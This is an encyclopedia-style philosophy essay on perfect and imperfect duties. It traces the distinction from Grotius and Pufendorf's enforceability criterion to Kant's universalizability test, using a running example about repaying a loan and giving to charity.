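# Perfect and Imperfect Duties: Non-Interference, Duties to Particular People, and General Charity

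## Three kinds of duty

In moral philosophy, a duty is something a person must do or must not do. Philosophers have long divided duties into perfect ones, such as keeping a promise and refraining from violence, and imperfect ones, such as charity, gratitude and mercy. On the most familiar account, a perfect duty specifies what a person has to do, while an imperfect duty is just as binding but leaves some of the details to her, such as whom to help and how much to give. The distinction comes from the natural law theorists of seventeenth-century Europe, who held that certain moral rules bind everyone, whatever laws their rulers make. Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) made it part of his ethics, and philosophers still use it, often when they ask what people with money to spare owe to poor strangers.

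It is easier to give examples of imperfect duties than to define them. According to Schroeder (2013), in *Imperfect Duties, Group Obligations, and Beneficence*, nearly everyone who believes in them counts charity as one, but they agree on very little else.

### One Monday

A woman called Ruth is late for work, and her neighbour has left a bicycle unlocked by the gate. Ruth must not take it. Some weeks ago she borrowed 500 dollars from Mary and promised to pay it back today, so she must repay Mary by tonight. In the evening Ruth reads an appeal from a charity that works with people in extreme poverty. She thinks she ought to give something to such people, through this charity or another, tonight or some other time.

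Leaving the bicycle alone is a negative duty, also called a duty of non-interference, which is a duty not to do something to others. Ruth can perform it towards every bicycle owner in the city at once by staying where she is.

Repaying Mary is a specific positive duty, which is a duty to do something for a particular person because of a promise, a debt, a role or a relationship. If Ruth had never borrowed the money, she would not have this duty.

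Giving to people in poverty is a general positive duty, which is a duty to help people at large, with no beneficiary named in advance. What it requires is usually called beneficence, which means acting to promote the good of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* distinguishes beneficence, the action, from benevolence, the character trait of being disposed to act for other people's benefit. If Ruth wrote a cheque without feeling any warmth, she would still be acting beneficently.

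Most writers would call the first two of Ruth's duties perfect and the third imperfect. This classification combines the answers to several questions, which are better asked separately.

### Four questions to ask of any duty

A duty is negative if it forbids an action and positive if it requires one. The bicycle example involves a negative duty, while the loan and charity examples involve positive duties.

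Ruth owes this duty to Mary, who has a right to be paid. People use "a right" for several things, including mere permissions, but the relevant kind here is what legal theorists call a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* defines a claim in terms of duty, so that A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. Mary is therefore a claimant, the person to whom Ruth owes the duty and whom Ruth wrongs if she doesn't pay. Mary can also waive her claim and tell Ruth to forget the money, but Ruth's employer or Mary's cousin cannot do that on Mary's behalf.

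The neighbour also has a claim, and can waive it for an afternoon by lending Ruth the bicycle. But the neighbour did not need any dealings with Ruth to acquire that claim. *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) contrasts duties of special relationship, which we owe only to the people who stand in that relationship to us, with the prohibitions on torture and unjust killing, which protect everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* likewise distinguishes obligations owed to some people from natural duties owed to all people simply as persons.

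Charity is usually thought to be owed to no one in particular, so it fits neither description well. Ruth owes it to every owner not to steal. She can satisfy all of them together, and each can complain individually if she takes what is theirs. But she cannot help every poor person. If she supports a clinic in one country, a hungry man in another has no obvious ground for saying that she kept back something of his. Those who believe in a right to welfare assistance would disagree, at least where a state holds the duty.

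Duties differ in how much latitude they leave, that is, how much freedom a person has in carrying them out. Ruth's debt to Mary fixes the recipient, the sum and the day, while charity lets her choose the recipient, method and occasion, and to some extent the amount. Even the debt leaves some freedom, since Ruth may pay in fives or hundreds, by cheque or in cash, but these choices would not normally matter to Mary. Philosophers are interested in freedom over choices that make a difference.

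*Types of Duties* (Breakey, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of discretion. One is judgement, where some answers are better than others and a person can get it wrong, though outsiders may be unable to tell whether she has. The other is plain choice, where nothing she picks can be a mistake. If Ruth may choose between two charities that do equal good, she has plain choice. If one of them wastes most of what it receives, she may have only the discretion to judge which is better.

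The three kinds of duty differ in whether anyone may enforce them. A court can order Ruth to repay the loan, and the police can make her give back the bicycle. On the traditional view, no one may force her to give to charity, even if she ought to.

| | Forbids or requires? | Owed to whom? | Fixes the act? | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the bicycle | Forbids | Everyone, here the neighbour | Yes | Yes |
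| Repaying Mary | Requires | Mary | Yes | Yes |
| Giving to people in poverty | Requires | No one in particular | No, it leaves latitude | Traditionally no |

### Where the answers come apart

Having a claimant, being exact and being enforceable are three separate properties of a duty, though they go together in the table. They line up more neatly in Ruth's Monday than in most cases. Breakey, who sorts duties along seven dimensions, warns that the links between them are only rarely conceptual, so knowing where a duty falls on one dimension seldom proves where it falls on another.

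A parent's duty to a child is the clearest example. The parent owes it to that child and cannot fulfil it by being kind to another child. In that respect it resembles the debt to Mary. But the parent has a lot of choice in how to bring the child up well. In Breakey's example, a father may take his children to the movies tomorrow or play with them at the creek this afternoon. Breakey calls this type of duty a responsibility, meaning that the goal, the person who has the duty and the person who benefits are all settled, but the means are not.

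If Ruth passes a stranger drowning in shallow water, she has a positive duty to rescue them that does not come from any promise or relationship. Yet the duty seems as exact as a debt, because she must pull out this particular person immediately. Breakey classes it as perfect and owed to the person in danger, but admits that this classification is contentious.

A duty of gratitude, like the duty to repay a loan, is owed to a particular person. Suppose a colleague once gave up a weekend to help Ruth move house. Ruth now owes him something, but Herman (2014), in *Thinking About Imperfect Duties*, points out that nothing fixes what the return should be, and that no one can claim a debt of gratitude as a matter of right. The colleague may feel let down if Ruth never does anything in return, but he has no right to demand it. Herman adds that the vagueness of the duty gives Ruth less freedom than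 one might expect, because owing gratitude to many people does not excuse her from making a return to one of them when she could.

A duty can also be enforceable without being exact. The law imposes a duty of care on drivers and doctors, among others, and punishes or charges them for failing in it, although no statute could list everything that taking care involves. A negative duty can also be owed to no one in particular. A factory owner ought not to pollute the air, but on Breakey's view she does not owe that to any one person who breathes it, even a neighbour with asthma. This example is debatable, since the neighbour might well think himself wronged.

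The beneficiary of a duty and its claimant, the person to whom it is owed, can be different people. If Amy promises Connie to help Connie's father around his house while Connie is away, the father benefits, but Amy owes the duty to Connie. Similarly, although Ruth's duty of charity is for the sake of poor people, it does not follow that she owes it to them.

### What "perfect" means

In "perfect duty", the word "perfect" has its older sense of "complete", from the Latin *perficere*, to finish or bring to an end. The word misleads modern readers, because a perfect duty need not be noble (paying a parking fee could qualify) and an imperfect duty is not defective or second-rate.

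The early writers applied "perfect", in the sense of "complete", to rights before duties. For them a perfect right was complete because its holder could use force or the courts to obtain what was due, and an imperfect one lacked that permission. Darwall (2023), in *Grotius*, traces the distinction to the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, while Liberty Matters' *On Duty Perfect and Imperfect* (2017) credits the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf with the labels. Herman also explains "imperfect" as "incomplete", but means that an imperfect duty gives a person an end, such as the good of others, without specifying which action to take.

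People who use "imperfect duty" in these two senses can misunderstand each other. Nicholas Buccola wrote that Frederick Douglass, the American abolitionist, believed individuals have an imperfect duty to use force in defence of other people's natural rights. Buccola had taken the term from a dictionary of philosophy, which defines an imperfect duty as one that other considerations may override and that allows considerable freedom in how to fulfil it. The Liberty Matters essay, written in reply, objected that for several centuries political philosophers had used the term for a duty that no one may enforce. The disagreement was only partly about the term, because the essay also denied that there is any duty to defend the rights of others.

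The distinction has more than two senses. Salam (2014), in *Perfect and Imperfect Rights, Duties and Obligations*, finds twelve ways of drawing it in Kant's writings alone and argues that they are not entirely consistent. Some of the twelve correspond to the four questions above: whether the duty allows latitude, whether others may compel its performance, whether a right corresponds to it, and whether it requires us to act or to refrain. The rest concern other matters, such as motive. Schroeder mentions a survey by George Rainbolt that lists eight accounts in the literature, but complains that it omits several important ones.

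The parent's duty is perfect if "perfect" means "owed to a claimant", but imperfect if it means "exact". Anyone who argues from the label to a conclusion about how parents should behave therefore has to say which meaning they are using, and the same applies to arguments about charity.

### How little may one give?

Ruth's latitude in responding to the appeal lets her choose how to help, but not whether to help. Treating giving as optional would confuse an imperfect duty with a supererogatory act, one that is good to do but beyond what duty requires. The standard example of supererogation, from J. O. Urmson's 1958 article "Saints and Heroes", is a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save the people around him. He does something splendid, but he would have done no wrong by holding back. Charity, by contrast, is a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002)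 reports a view common among Kant scholars that imperfect duties are no less compelling than perfect ones and differ only in how far they specify the way they must be fulfilled.

A person can usually do more charity than duty requires, and the extra is still charity. Repaying a loan is different. If Ruth owes Mary 500 dollars and gives her 600, the extra 100 is a present, not part of the repayment. With charity, then, there is some amount of giving at which duty stops and supererogation begins, but it is hard to say what that amount is.

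Some philosophers put that point at zero. Bernard Gert held that moral rules forbid causing harm, and that helping people is an admirable ideal that becomes a duty only for those in special roles, such as nurses. In *Help and beneficence*, Murphy (2020) describes a similar minimal position, on which we must help only those who stand in some special relation to us. He notes that this position has trouble with emergencies in which someone could save a stranger's life with little sacrifice. Without the restriction, however, we face the problem of how much we must sacrifice for everyone else, which Murphy calls intractable.

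If Ruth earns 50,000 dollars a year, one percent of her income is 500 dollars, the amount she owes Mary. Schroeder thinks it obvious that giving one percent of income is not enough to satisfy the duty of charity. Peter Singer, the best-known advocate of demanding duties to the poor, has at times proposed a public standard of about ten percent as a minimum, which for Ruth is 5,000 dollars. Kant gave no figure. He held that we must give up some of our own welfare for others, but that this duty is limited and no one can fix the limit in the abstract.

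The duty of charity may not be a duty to give a specific amount. Breakey lists several things it might require. If it requires a set amount, like a tithe, Ruth can work out when she has finished. If it requires a definite result, such as relief for the homeless people in her neighbourhood, she has done enough when they have it. It might instead require her to become a charitable person, or to make the relief of poverty one of the aims of her life and take it as seriously as people take a vocation. Her bank statements could not prove that she had done either of these, though a lack of any donations would be some evidence that she had not.

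Schroeder raises the difficulty from the meaning of "duty". A duty is something a person must do, so it has to require some minimum. If Ruth may always give less, down to nothing, it is hard to see what the duty amounts to. If there is a sum below which she may not go, then she has to give that sum, and she is free to choose the amount only above it, where further giving is no longer required. This leaves open how little Ruth can give and still fulfil the duty, if charity is a duty with latitude.

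## Perfect and imperfect rights in Grotius, Pufendorf and Wolff

The seventeenth-century lawyers who introduced the distinction were more concerned with whether anyone could make someone like Ruth give than with how much she should give. They called a duty perfect if someone could enforce it.

### Rights that justify a war

Hugo Grotius (1583–1645) took up the question while writing about war, which he saw as the way people settle disputes when they share no civil law. In *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625), he describes a right as a moral quality that entitles a person to have or do something. He calls this quality a "faculty" when it is perfect and an "aptitude" when it is imperfect. Faculties include a person's liberty, his property, his authority over his children and his power to demand what another person owes him. An aptitude is closer to merit. It would be fitting for the person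 to have the thing, but he cannot yet call it his own. Mary's right to the 500 dollars is a faculty. The colleague who once helped Ruth move house has at most an aptitude for a favour in return.

In the chapter *On the Unjust Causes of War*, Grotius concludes that no one may exact charity, generosity, gratitude or pity by arms or through a court. His example, in the fuller translation that Salam uses, is Rome's war against the king of Cyprus on a charge of ingratitude, which he considers unjust. He argues that if a benefactor had a right to a return, the kindness would have been a contract.

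This is a good argument about gratitude, but it does not extend to charity, because a rich man who ought to feed a hungry one has not received a favour that compulsion could spoil. For charity, Grotius relies on the more general premise that a moral reason to do something does not by itself give anyone else a right to exact it.

### Grain in a famine

Grotius thought that charity could sometimes be compelled. In *The Causes of Undertaking War for Others*, he considers a weak city whose enemy demands that it surrender an innocent citizen. Strict right does not oblige the citizen to give himself up, but charity does. The Spanish theologian Domingo de Soto had argued that the city may not force him to go, just as no one can compel a rich man to give alms, even though he must give them. Grotius replies that this is true only between equals. Equals may compel each other to do only what is strictly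 owed, but a superior may also compel his subjects to perform other duties, and may pass laws that require acts of benevolence. Salam quotes an example that the abridged English version leaves out: during a grain famine, a city may compel its citizens to contribute what they have to the common store.

Salam observes that this makes the definition unclear. It could mean that the law must never enforce an imperfect duty, or only that it need not. Only the second reading fits the famine case. One could then say that equals may enforce perfect duties against each other, while imperfect duties become enforceable only when someone with authority makes a law about them. Even then, the power to compel belongs to the ruler, and it doesn't follow that a hungry citizen has a claim against the farmer next door.

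So if charity is imperfect in Grotius's sense, that doesn't count against taxing Ruth to relieve poverty. Grotius even says that when the state needs supplies, a subject has a stronger obligation to contribute than to pay his creditors, so Ruth might have to pay a famine levy before she repaid Mary.

### Pufendorf's explanation

Samuel Pufendorf (1632–1694), who taught natural law at Heidelberg and Lund, kept enforceability as the criterion. In the passages Salam quotes, people outside any state may use violence to obtain what others owe them perfectly, and people within a state may sue for it. Someone who does not receive what he is owed imperfectly may only complain of the other person's inhumanity.

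Pufendorf also tried to explain why some duties are enforceable and others are not. He held that natural law requires people to maintain a peaceable social life, and that some rules of natural law are needed for society to exist at all, while others improve it. He thought it reasonable to enforce the first kind more strictly because we need them more. He put humanity, beneficence and gratitude among the duties that people should perform voluntarily.

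This is partly right, since force is dangerous and it makes sense to reserve it for what people cannot do without. But that supports only a presumption, and duties often have one of the two properties without the other. Society would survive if Ruth never repaid Mary, yet Mary may sue. Pufendorf could answer that the general practice of repaying debts is what matters, because few people would lend without it. But then he should judge charity by its general practice too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pufendorf's Moral and Political Philosophy* reports his view that human beings cannot secure their basic needs without each other's aid. A society in which no one ever helped the destitute might not survive a bad harvest, so some duties of aid seem to belong with the rules that keep society in existence.

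Salam raises a different objection. Pufendorf believed that states exist to secure the public welfare as well as to restrain evil, and he allowed civil laws to regulate whatever the good of the state and its citizens requires. On that view, states may properly legislate on duties that merely improve society.

Whether a duty is fit for enforcement also depends on factors other than its importance, some of which Pufendorf mentions. He doubted that all the courts together could handle cases of ingratitude, because the circumstances that make a benefit larger or smaller are so difficult to weigh. He also wanted good people to have the chance to act well without compulsion and to win public credit for it.

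Salam tests this last reason on three examples. A law that requires careful driving does good even if drivers obey it only because they fear being sued, and Pufendorf can hardly object, since he says that lawmakers are satisfied with outward performance. A birthday greeting sent to avoid a penalty is worth nothing. Rescue is harder to judge. Salam cites Landes and Posner (1978), who argue that public praise motivates rescuers more than the threat of punishment would, so a law requiring rescue might lead to fewer rescues. If they are right, there is a case against enforcing the duty to rescue, even though saving a life matters far more than repaying most debts.

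Duties to particular people can also be either perfect or imperfect by this criterion. Pufendorf, in *Of the Law of Nature and Nations* (1672), recognises imperfect promises, which oblige the person who makes them but confer no right. If Ruth had made Mary such a promise to give her 500 dollars on Monday, her duty would be imperfect even though it specified a person, a sum and a day.

### The starving man's bread

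Grotius and Pufendorf both held that a man who will otherwise starve may take a loaf from someone who has plenty, but they justified the taking in different ways. If only enforceability mattered, the man would have to go without, because the owner has a perfect right to his property and only an imperfect duty to feed him.

Grotius argues in *The General Rights of Things* that the starving man does not commit theft. People once used the earth in common and later introduced private property by express or tacit agreement. Grotius thinks it reasonable to suppose that they intended to depart as little as possible from natural equity, so the original right to use things revives in extreme necessity. On the same principle, a ship's company that is running out of food must pool its provisions, and people may pull down a house to stop a fire from spreading. Grotius says that the rule does not rest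 on charity alone. The owner's right to exclude the starving man has lapsed, so the man is not enforcing a duty to be generous when he takes what he needs.

Grotius adds some restrictions. The man must first appeal to a magistrate or plead with the owner, may not take from an owner who is in equal need, and must make restitution if he ever can. In the English translation, Grotius explains restitution by saying that the man had no "full and perfect right" but a kind of permission that lasted as long as the necessity. He is discussing repayment there, so the passage is weak evidence that he classes this permission as an imperfect right in the technical sense.

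Pufendorf rejected this theory, for reasons that Salam quotes. He objected that if necessity makes goods common again, a strong man may take bread from an owner who is starving too. Grotius has a good answer. The starving owner may keep his bread because, even when everything was common, no one could justly take what another person had already seized for his own use, just as a spectator in a public theatre is entitled to the seat he occupies.

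Pufendorf also asked why anyone should have to give back what he took by right. This objection is harder for Grotius to answer. He can say that the founders of property reserved only a limited right, but he has little independent evidence for the limit. Finally, Pufendorf complained, not entirely fairly, that the theory would let idle people live off the industrious. *The General Rights of Things* cites Solon's rule that a man may draw water from his neighbour's well only after digging forty cubits down in his own, and Plutarch's comment that Solon meant to relieve necessity without encouraging sloth.

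Pufendorf's own justification starts from a rich man's imperfect obligation to help people who are in need through no fault of their own. Normally no one may force him to help, because he should have the chance to show good will and earn gratitude. But if he refuses someone in extreme need, that person may appeal to a magistrate or, when there is no time, take what he needs by force or stealth. The person in need must already have tried begging, buying and offering to work. Pufendorf says that an owner who refuses to show humanity deserves to lose his property as well as his merit.

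Pufendorf's account is harder to reconcile with the criterion of enforcement than Grotius's. Grotius can say that the taker enforces nothing and only uses what the owner may no longer withhold. For Pufendorf, the taker enforces a duty of humanity, and may do so without waiting for a ruler to pass a law. Whether a duty is enforceable then depends partly on how desperate the taker is.

### Which duty gives way

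Suppose Ruth has only 500 dollars and can either repay Mary or feed a family in a famine. If perfect duties always take priority, she must repay Mary. Salam finds no such ranking in Grotius. The closest Grotius comes is a remark that a prohibition with a penalty should prevail over one without, but he is discussing how to interpret a document whose parts conflict. He also says that an oath is not valid if keeping it would hinder a greater moral good.

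Pufendorf writes that "an imperfect obligation gives way to a perfect obligation", and that a person who cannot satisfy both should pay a contractual debt before a debt of gratitude. Salam argues that Pufendorf abandons this principle when he discusses the starving man, because in that case the duty to give aid prevails over the duty to respect property.

Salam poses a dilemma. If the duty to give aid became a legal duty only when the owner refused, he would already have broken it by the time it existed. If it were a legal duty from the start, he could no longer show that he was giving freely. Salam concludes that the duty remains purely moral throughout and yet outweighs a legal one. But the first half of the dilemma is weak, because an owner who has turned a beggar away can still obey a magistrate who then orders him to hand over the bread. Pufendorf mentions such an appeal to a magistrate.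 He also says that extreme necessity gives a person as much right to this aid as to things that others owe him perfectly. It is more natural to conclude that the imperfect duty has become enforceable than that it has outweighed a perfect one.

Pufendorf also denies that the taker commits theft, so he may not think the taker breaches any perfect duty. He and Grotius treat lying the same way. Both hold that lying is always wrong but allow a person to say something false to protect the innocent. Grotius counts a false statement as a lie only if it violates the hearer's right to judge freely, a right that other rights can override. Pufendorf distinguishes logical truth from "moral truth" and condemns only moral falsehood. Salam treats these cases as further evidence that neither man really put rules about actions ahead of good ends. It would be more exact to say that they narrowed the rules until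 the conflict disappeared. Pufendorf could then keep his ranking, but it no longer decides the hard cases, which depend on what counts as theft or a lie.

On Salam's reading, Christian Wolff (1679–1754), the German philosopher whose system dominated the universities of Kant's youth, took the opposite side. His highest principle was to do whatever makes oneself and others more perfect. Salam says that Wolff called the duties of conscience "perfect" and contractual obligations "imperfect", and gave conscience priority. On this view, a promise binds only because keeping it does good, so one should break it if breaking it would do more good. Ruth could then feed the family and leave Mary unpaid.

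Salam cites Wolff's *Ethics* for the point about promises, but he quotes no passage in which Wolff swaps the two labels, so that part of the reading is less secure. If it is wrong, Wolff still disagreed with Pufendorf about which duty comes first, but not about what to call the two duties.

### What Kant inherited

For more than twenty years, Kant taught natural law from the textbook *Natural Law* by Achenwall, a jurist in the tradition of Leibniz and Wolff. Gregory reports that it opens by defining its subject as the knowledge of perfect natural laws, or of external natural rights and obligations. A chapter of its companion volume, *Prolegomena to Natural Law*, is titled "Perfect Obligation as External Obligation". Achenwall thus used "perfect" for what people owe one another outwardly, much as Pufendorf had, even if Wolff had exchanged the labels.

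Kant kept external compulsion as one mark of a perfect duty and held that perfect duties take priority. But in a note to the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he warned that his use of the terms differed from that of "the schools". There he defined a perfect duty as one that allows no exception for the sake of inclination, and he accepted that a person can have perfect duties to himself, such as the duty not to commit suicide. No one else could sue or go to war to enforce a duty of that kind.

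Pufendorf's theory left little room for such duties. He thought that obligation comes from a superior, and a section heading in his treatise states that no one can be obliged to himself. Hüning argues that Wolff prepared the way for Kant by basing obligation on a free moral subject who binds himself, whereas Pufendorf had based it on the will of God. If a duty can be perfect when no one else could enforce it, something other than enforceability must make it perfect. Kant looked for this in a person's maxim, the principle on which she acts, and asked whether everyone could act on it.

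## How Kant derives perfect and imperfect duties

Suppose Ruth has not yet borrowed anything from Mary. She needs 500 dollars and is thinking of promising to pay it back, though she knows she will never be able to. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says to act only on a maxim that one can at the same time will to be a universal law. His examples suggest a four-step procedure for working out whether Ruth may make the promise.

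1. Ruth states her maxim, which has to include what she will do and for what purpose.
2. She imagines that the maxim is a law of nature, so that everyone in her position acts on it. She has to live in that world too.
3. She asks whether she can conceive of this world while still acting on the maxim herself. If she cannot, philosophers say that the maxim produces a contradiction in conception.
4. If she can conceive of it, she asks whether she can also will it without conflicting with something that any rational being has to will. If she cannot, the maxim produces a contradiction in the will.

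Kant says that a maxim conflicts with perfect duty, which he calls "strict or narrow" duty, if no one can even conceive of it as a universal law. It conflicts only with imperfect duty, which he calls "wide" duty, if people can conceive of it as a universal law but cannot will it to be one.

Hope (2022), in *Perfect and Imperfect Duty*, reads this passage as Kant's definition of the two terms and points out that it is entirely negative. It identifies maxims that a person has a duty to reject.

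### Four examples

Kant applies the test to two duties that people have to themselves and two that they have to others.

| | Perfect duty (contradiction in conception) | Imperfect duty (contradiction in the will only) |
|---|---|---|
| To oneself | Not to commit suicide to escape misery | To develop one's talents |
| To others | Not to make a false promise to get a loan | To help people in need |

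Kant considers a man whose maxim is to shorten his life, out of self-love, when living longer threatens to bring more pain than pleasure. Kant argues that the function of self-love is to further life. A nature in which the same feeling regularly destroyed life would contradict itself, so no one can conceive of the maxim as a law of nature.

The argument against suicide is the weakest of the four. In *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, Korsgaard (1985) objects that nothing commits the suicidal man to the purpose Kant assigns to self-love. He doesn't intend to use the instinct for self-preservation and may not care whether anyone has it. If he wants release from misery, he would still get it in a world where everyone in his condition did the same.

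In the example about talents, a comfortable man would rather enjoy himself than develop his abilities. Kant accepts that a whole people could live like this. But he thinks no rational being can will it, because a rational being necessarily wants its abilities developed for all the ends they might serve. The argument does not depend on the man's present tastes, because he will need some abilities to get whatever he comes to want later.

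### The false promise

Ruth's plan to deceive Mary is the example that suits the test best. Kant's argument against it has the following steps.

1. Ruth's maxim is to borrow money when she is short of it and promise to repay, although she knows that she never will.
2. If this were a law of nature, everyone who was short of money would make such promises.
3. Lenders would then stop believing them and would laugh at anyone who made one.
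4. A borrower cannot get a loan with a promise that the lender does not believe.
5. Ruth intends to get her loan with just such a promise.
6. So she cannot consistently will her own maxim and also will that everyone act on it.

The third step relies on the fact that people learn not to trust those who cheat them, but hardly anyone would dispute this.

Philosophers disagree about what the contradiction is. On a logical reading, the practice of promising would die out, so Ruth would be trying to conceive of herself making a promise in a world without promises. Korsgaard prefers a practical reading, on which the promise would no longer get Ruth the money. Kant holds that anyone who wills an end also wills the necessary means to it, so far as she is rational. Ruth wills to get money by a promise, but she also wills a world in which promises cannot get it, and so she wills the defeat of her own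 purpose.

This helps answer John Stuart Mill's objection that Kant never finds a contradiction and only shows that universal wrongdoing would have consequences no one would choose. On Korsgaard's reading, the argument doesn't depend on whether those consequences are bad. Hegel objected, about a similar example, that a world without deposits involves no contradiction, and one could say the same of a world without promises. Korsgaard agrees that such a world is possible, but Ruth cannot will it while relying on a promise to get her loan. Her deceit works only because other borrowers are honest, which is a plausible account of what is wrong with it.

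F. H. Bradley thought that Kant's test would rule out charity as well, because if everyone helped the poor, there would soon be no poor people left to help. But someone who gives to the poor aims to relieve their poverty. A world without poverty would achieve that aim, so Korsgaard finds no contradiction in everyone giving.

### Refusing to help

Kant's fourth example is a man who is doing well and sees others struggling. He will not take anything from them or envy them, but he does not want to help them either. Kant thinks that the human race could survive if everyone took this attitude. It might even do better than it does now, when people talk about sympathy and then cheat each other whenever they can. So there is no contradiction in conception, and Kant has to show that the man cannot will such a world.

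1. The man's maxim is never to help others in need, because their troubles are no concern of his.
2. If this were a law of nature, no one would ever help anyone.
3. The man may at some time need the help of others.
4. In that case he would will that someone help him, as a means to his own ends.
5. But by willing the law, he has willed that no one do so.
6. So his will conflicts with itself.

If everyone refused to help others, the man would still achieve the purpose in his maxim, which is to save himself money and trouble. On Korsgaard's reading, universal refusal would instead defeat purposes that belong to having a will at all, such as being able to pursue one's ends effectively and to take up new ones. That is why his maxim does not produce a contradiction in conception, and why the duty to help is imperfect.

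Barbara Herman denies that the argument is an appeal to self-interest. It looks like one, and people have read it that way since Schopenhauer, according to *Herman and Mutual Aid (I)* (2012), a commentary on her 1984 essay "Mutual Aid". If helping others were a kind of insurance, how much a person ought to help would depend on how likely she was to need help and how much risk she was willing to take. A healthy gambler would have very little duty to help anyone. Also, if Ruth ignores an appeal tonight, that does not cause everyone else to ignore her later, so a purely selfish person would have little to fear from refusing.

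### The rich man and the Stoic

Someone might therefore accept the world that Kant describes. A rich man could buy most of what other people need as a favour, since a world without help could still have trade. A hardy woman with less money might prefer going without to relying on anyone. Kant himself says in a note to the *Groundwork* that many people would gladly agree to receive no help if this excused them from giving any. He uses this to argue that the Golden Rule, which tells people to treat others as they would like to be treated, cannot be the basis of duties of love. The same objection would apply to his own argument if it depended on what people would like.

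Herman's reply starts from the three means by which people achieve their ends: their own powers, physical things, and the services of others. No one can be certain that the first two will always be enough. The rich man's fortune is no use to him if he is lying unconscious by a road and the only people who pass have no interest in being paid.

The hardy woman can try to avoid the problem by giving up any end for which she would need help. Herman calls such a person a "negative Stoic". She would have to value her independence above everything else she cares about, and she might one day need help to resist the temptation to abandon it. Herman's main answer is that there are some ends a rational being cannot give up. These concern "true needs", Herman's term for what a person must have to go on acting as a rational agent. If the hardy woman gave up being able to choose and act, as she might give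 up mountaineering, she would no longer count as willing anything.

*Herman and Mutual Aid (I)* questions whether the argument against the Stoic is conclusive and whether an appeal to true needs differs from an appeal to prudence. Generosity can even leave a person's own true needs unmet. A rich person might, for example, give away money he later needs for an expensive medical treatment.

This last example is not a serious problem for Kant, because he does not promise that helping others will benefit the helper. His test is whether the rich man can will that no one should ever help anyone, given that he is the sort of being who may need help. The argument relies on facts about human dependence, not on a forecast of the rich man's own prospects. Hope's reading supports a similar reply, because it requires a person who proposes a law for everyone to adopt it for reasons that everyone could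 share. The rich man's reason is that he can manage alone, which gives no reason to adopt the law to someone who cannot.

According to *Herman on Mutual Aid (II)* (2012), Herman's argument implies that rational beings who did not depend on one another would have no duty of beneficence. This is surprising, because Kant says that moral laws hold for all rational beings. Herman answers that the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme principle of morality, would still bind such beings but would give them different duties. The argument also covers only true needs. If Ruth helps a neighbour find a better recipe for bread, she does something kind, but on Herman's account she probably had no duty to do it, because the neighbour's ability to act did not depend on the recipe.

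### Which policy of helping?

Even if the argument works, it only shows that one may not adopt a policy of never helping. Galvin (2025) points out in *Kant on Imperfect Duties* that Kant's example leaves open which policy to adopt instead. Ruth might resolve to help as much as she can, or to give a modest amount each year. She might help on every occasion or only on some, and she might put her friends first. Kant's argument rules out none of these policies, and few people who turn down an appeal have adopted a policy of never helping.

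Galvin considers a maxim of helping others within the limits set by other duties, but not on every occasion or always as much as possible, especially when helping would be too burdensome. If everyone followed it, Ruth might need help one day and get too little or none. But she would have willed only that help be uncertain, not that no one help her. Galvin argues that willing something uncertain is different from willing a contradiction, so this maxim passes the test.

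That seems right about the argument in its simplest form. A person who has to will that help be available can accept that it will sometimes fail to arrive, as it does now. Herman's concept of true needs might support a stricter result, since a person who is drowning needs more than a general practice of occasional kindness. But ruling out the more relaxed policies would require a further argument, which the fourth example doesn't contain. The example shows that Ruth may not be indifferent to people in poverty, but leaves open whether she should give them 500 dollars or 5,000.

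### Killing for convenience

The test also seems to go wrong about killing, a much graver matter. In "Murder and Mayhem" (1989), Herman considers the maxim of killing whenever necessary to get what one wants. If everyone acted on it, the world would be violent and have fewer people, but we can conceive of such a world. Herman remarks that Hobbes described it in some detail.

According to Korsgaard, killing differs from false promising because a promise only works within a practice that people maintain by mostly keeping their promises, while killing works by the laws of nature. However many people kill, killing remains possible and still results in death. Her example is a parent who kills children that cry more than average at night, in order to get enough sleep. Every parent could do this and still get enough sleep.

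Still, no one can will the maxim of killing for convenience as a universal law. Herman argues that every agent has to will the conditions of her own continued agency, and that these include other people treating her life as a limit on what they may do. So the maxim produces a contradiction in the will. But contradictions in the will give rise to imperfect duties, which leave latitude. Ruth may sometimes not help, as long as she doesn't have a policy of never helping. By the same reasoning, it seems, she may sometimes kill, as long as she doesn't have a policy of killing.

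One response is to argue that murder does involve a contradiction in conception. Korsgaard imagines someone who murders a rival to get a job. He wants to keep the job, but he could not do so if everyone who wanted it were ready to murder him, so universal murder would defeat his purpose. This works for killers who want something lasting, but Korsgaard admits that it does not cover a person who kills out of hatred or for revenge, since he wants only the death. Donald Wilson, in *Murder and Violence in Kantian Ethics*, adds that the argument misdescribes what is wrong with murder, which is surely not that it takes unfair advantage of other people's restraint.

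Herman's own solution distinguishes two kinds of violence. Coercive violence, such as threatening to shoot someone unless he hands over his money, tries to control the victim's will. Herman argues that this produces a contradiction in conception, because in a world of universal coercion no one could reliably act for their own reasons. Violence that merely stops or destroys the victim produces only a contradiction in the will. Herman therefore counts the duty not to commit it as imperfect, but denies that this makes the duty minor or open to exceptions for self-interest. Wilson replies that if perfect duties are also the more stringent ones, a threat would be worse than brute violence simply because it manipulates someone, which is hard to believe.

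Kleingeld (2018), in *A Contradiction of the Right Kind*, argues that this is not a real problem. Kant says that we may act only on maxims that we can will as universal laws. He does not allow us to act, even occasionally, on maxims that produce the milder kind of contradiction. So if the maxim of killing for convenience produces any contradiction, acting on it is always wrong.

Kleingeld thinks the problem seemed real because "nonbeneficence" can mean different things. Kleingeld describes a medical student, Immanuela, whose principle is to help others. Immanuela spends a week studying for her exams in a remote place and helps no one, but she would look after an injured hiker who turned up. Her brother Vic is also studying and helps no one, but his principle is never to help, and he is also willing to kill for convenience. If the hiker knocked on his door, he would ignore her, and if the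 knocking began to annoy him, he would kill her to stop it.

Immanuela's week is permissible because she has kept her maxim of helping others and is letting another duty, developing her talents, limit how she acts on it for a few days. Vic is acting on a maxim that fails the test. Latitude applies to the maxim of helping, which passes, so it never permits anyone to act on the maxim of not helping. The inference in Herman's comparison is invalid because the fact that Immanuela may sometimes not help does not imply that Vic may sometimes kill.

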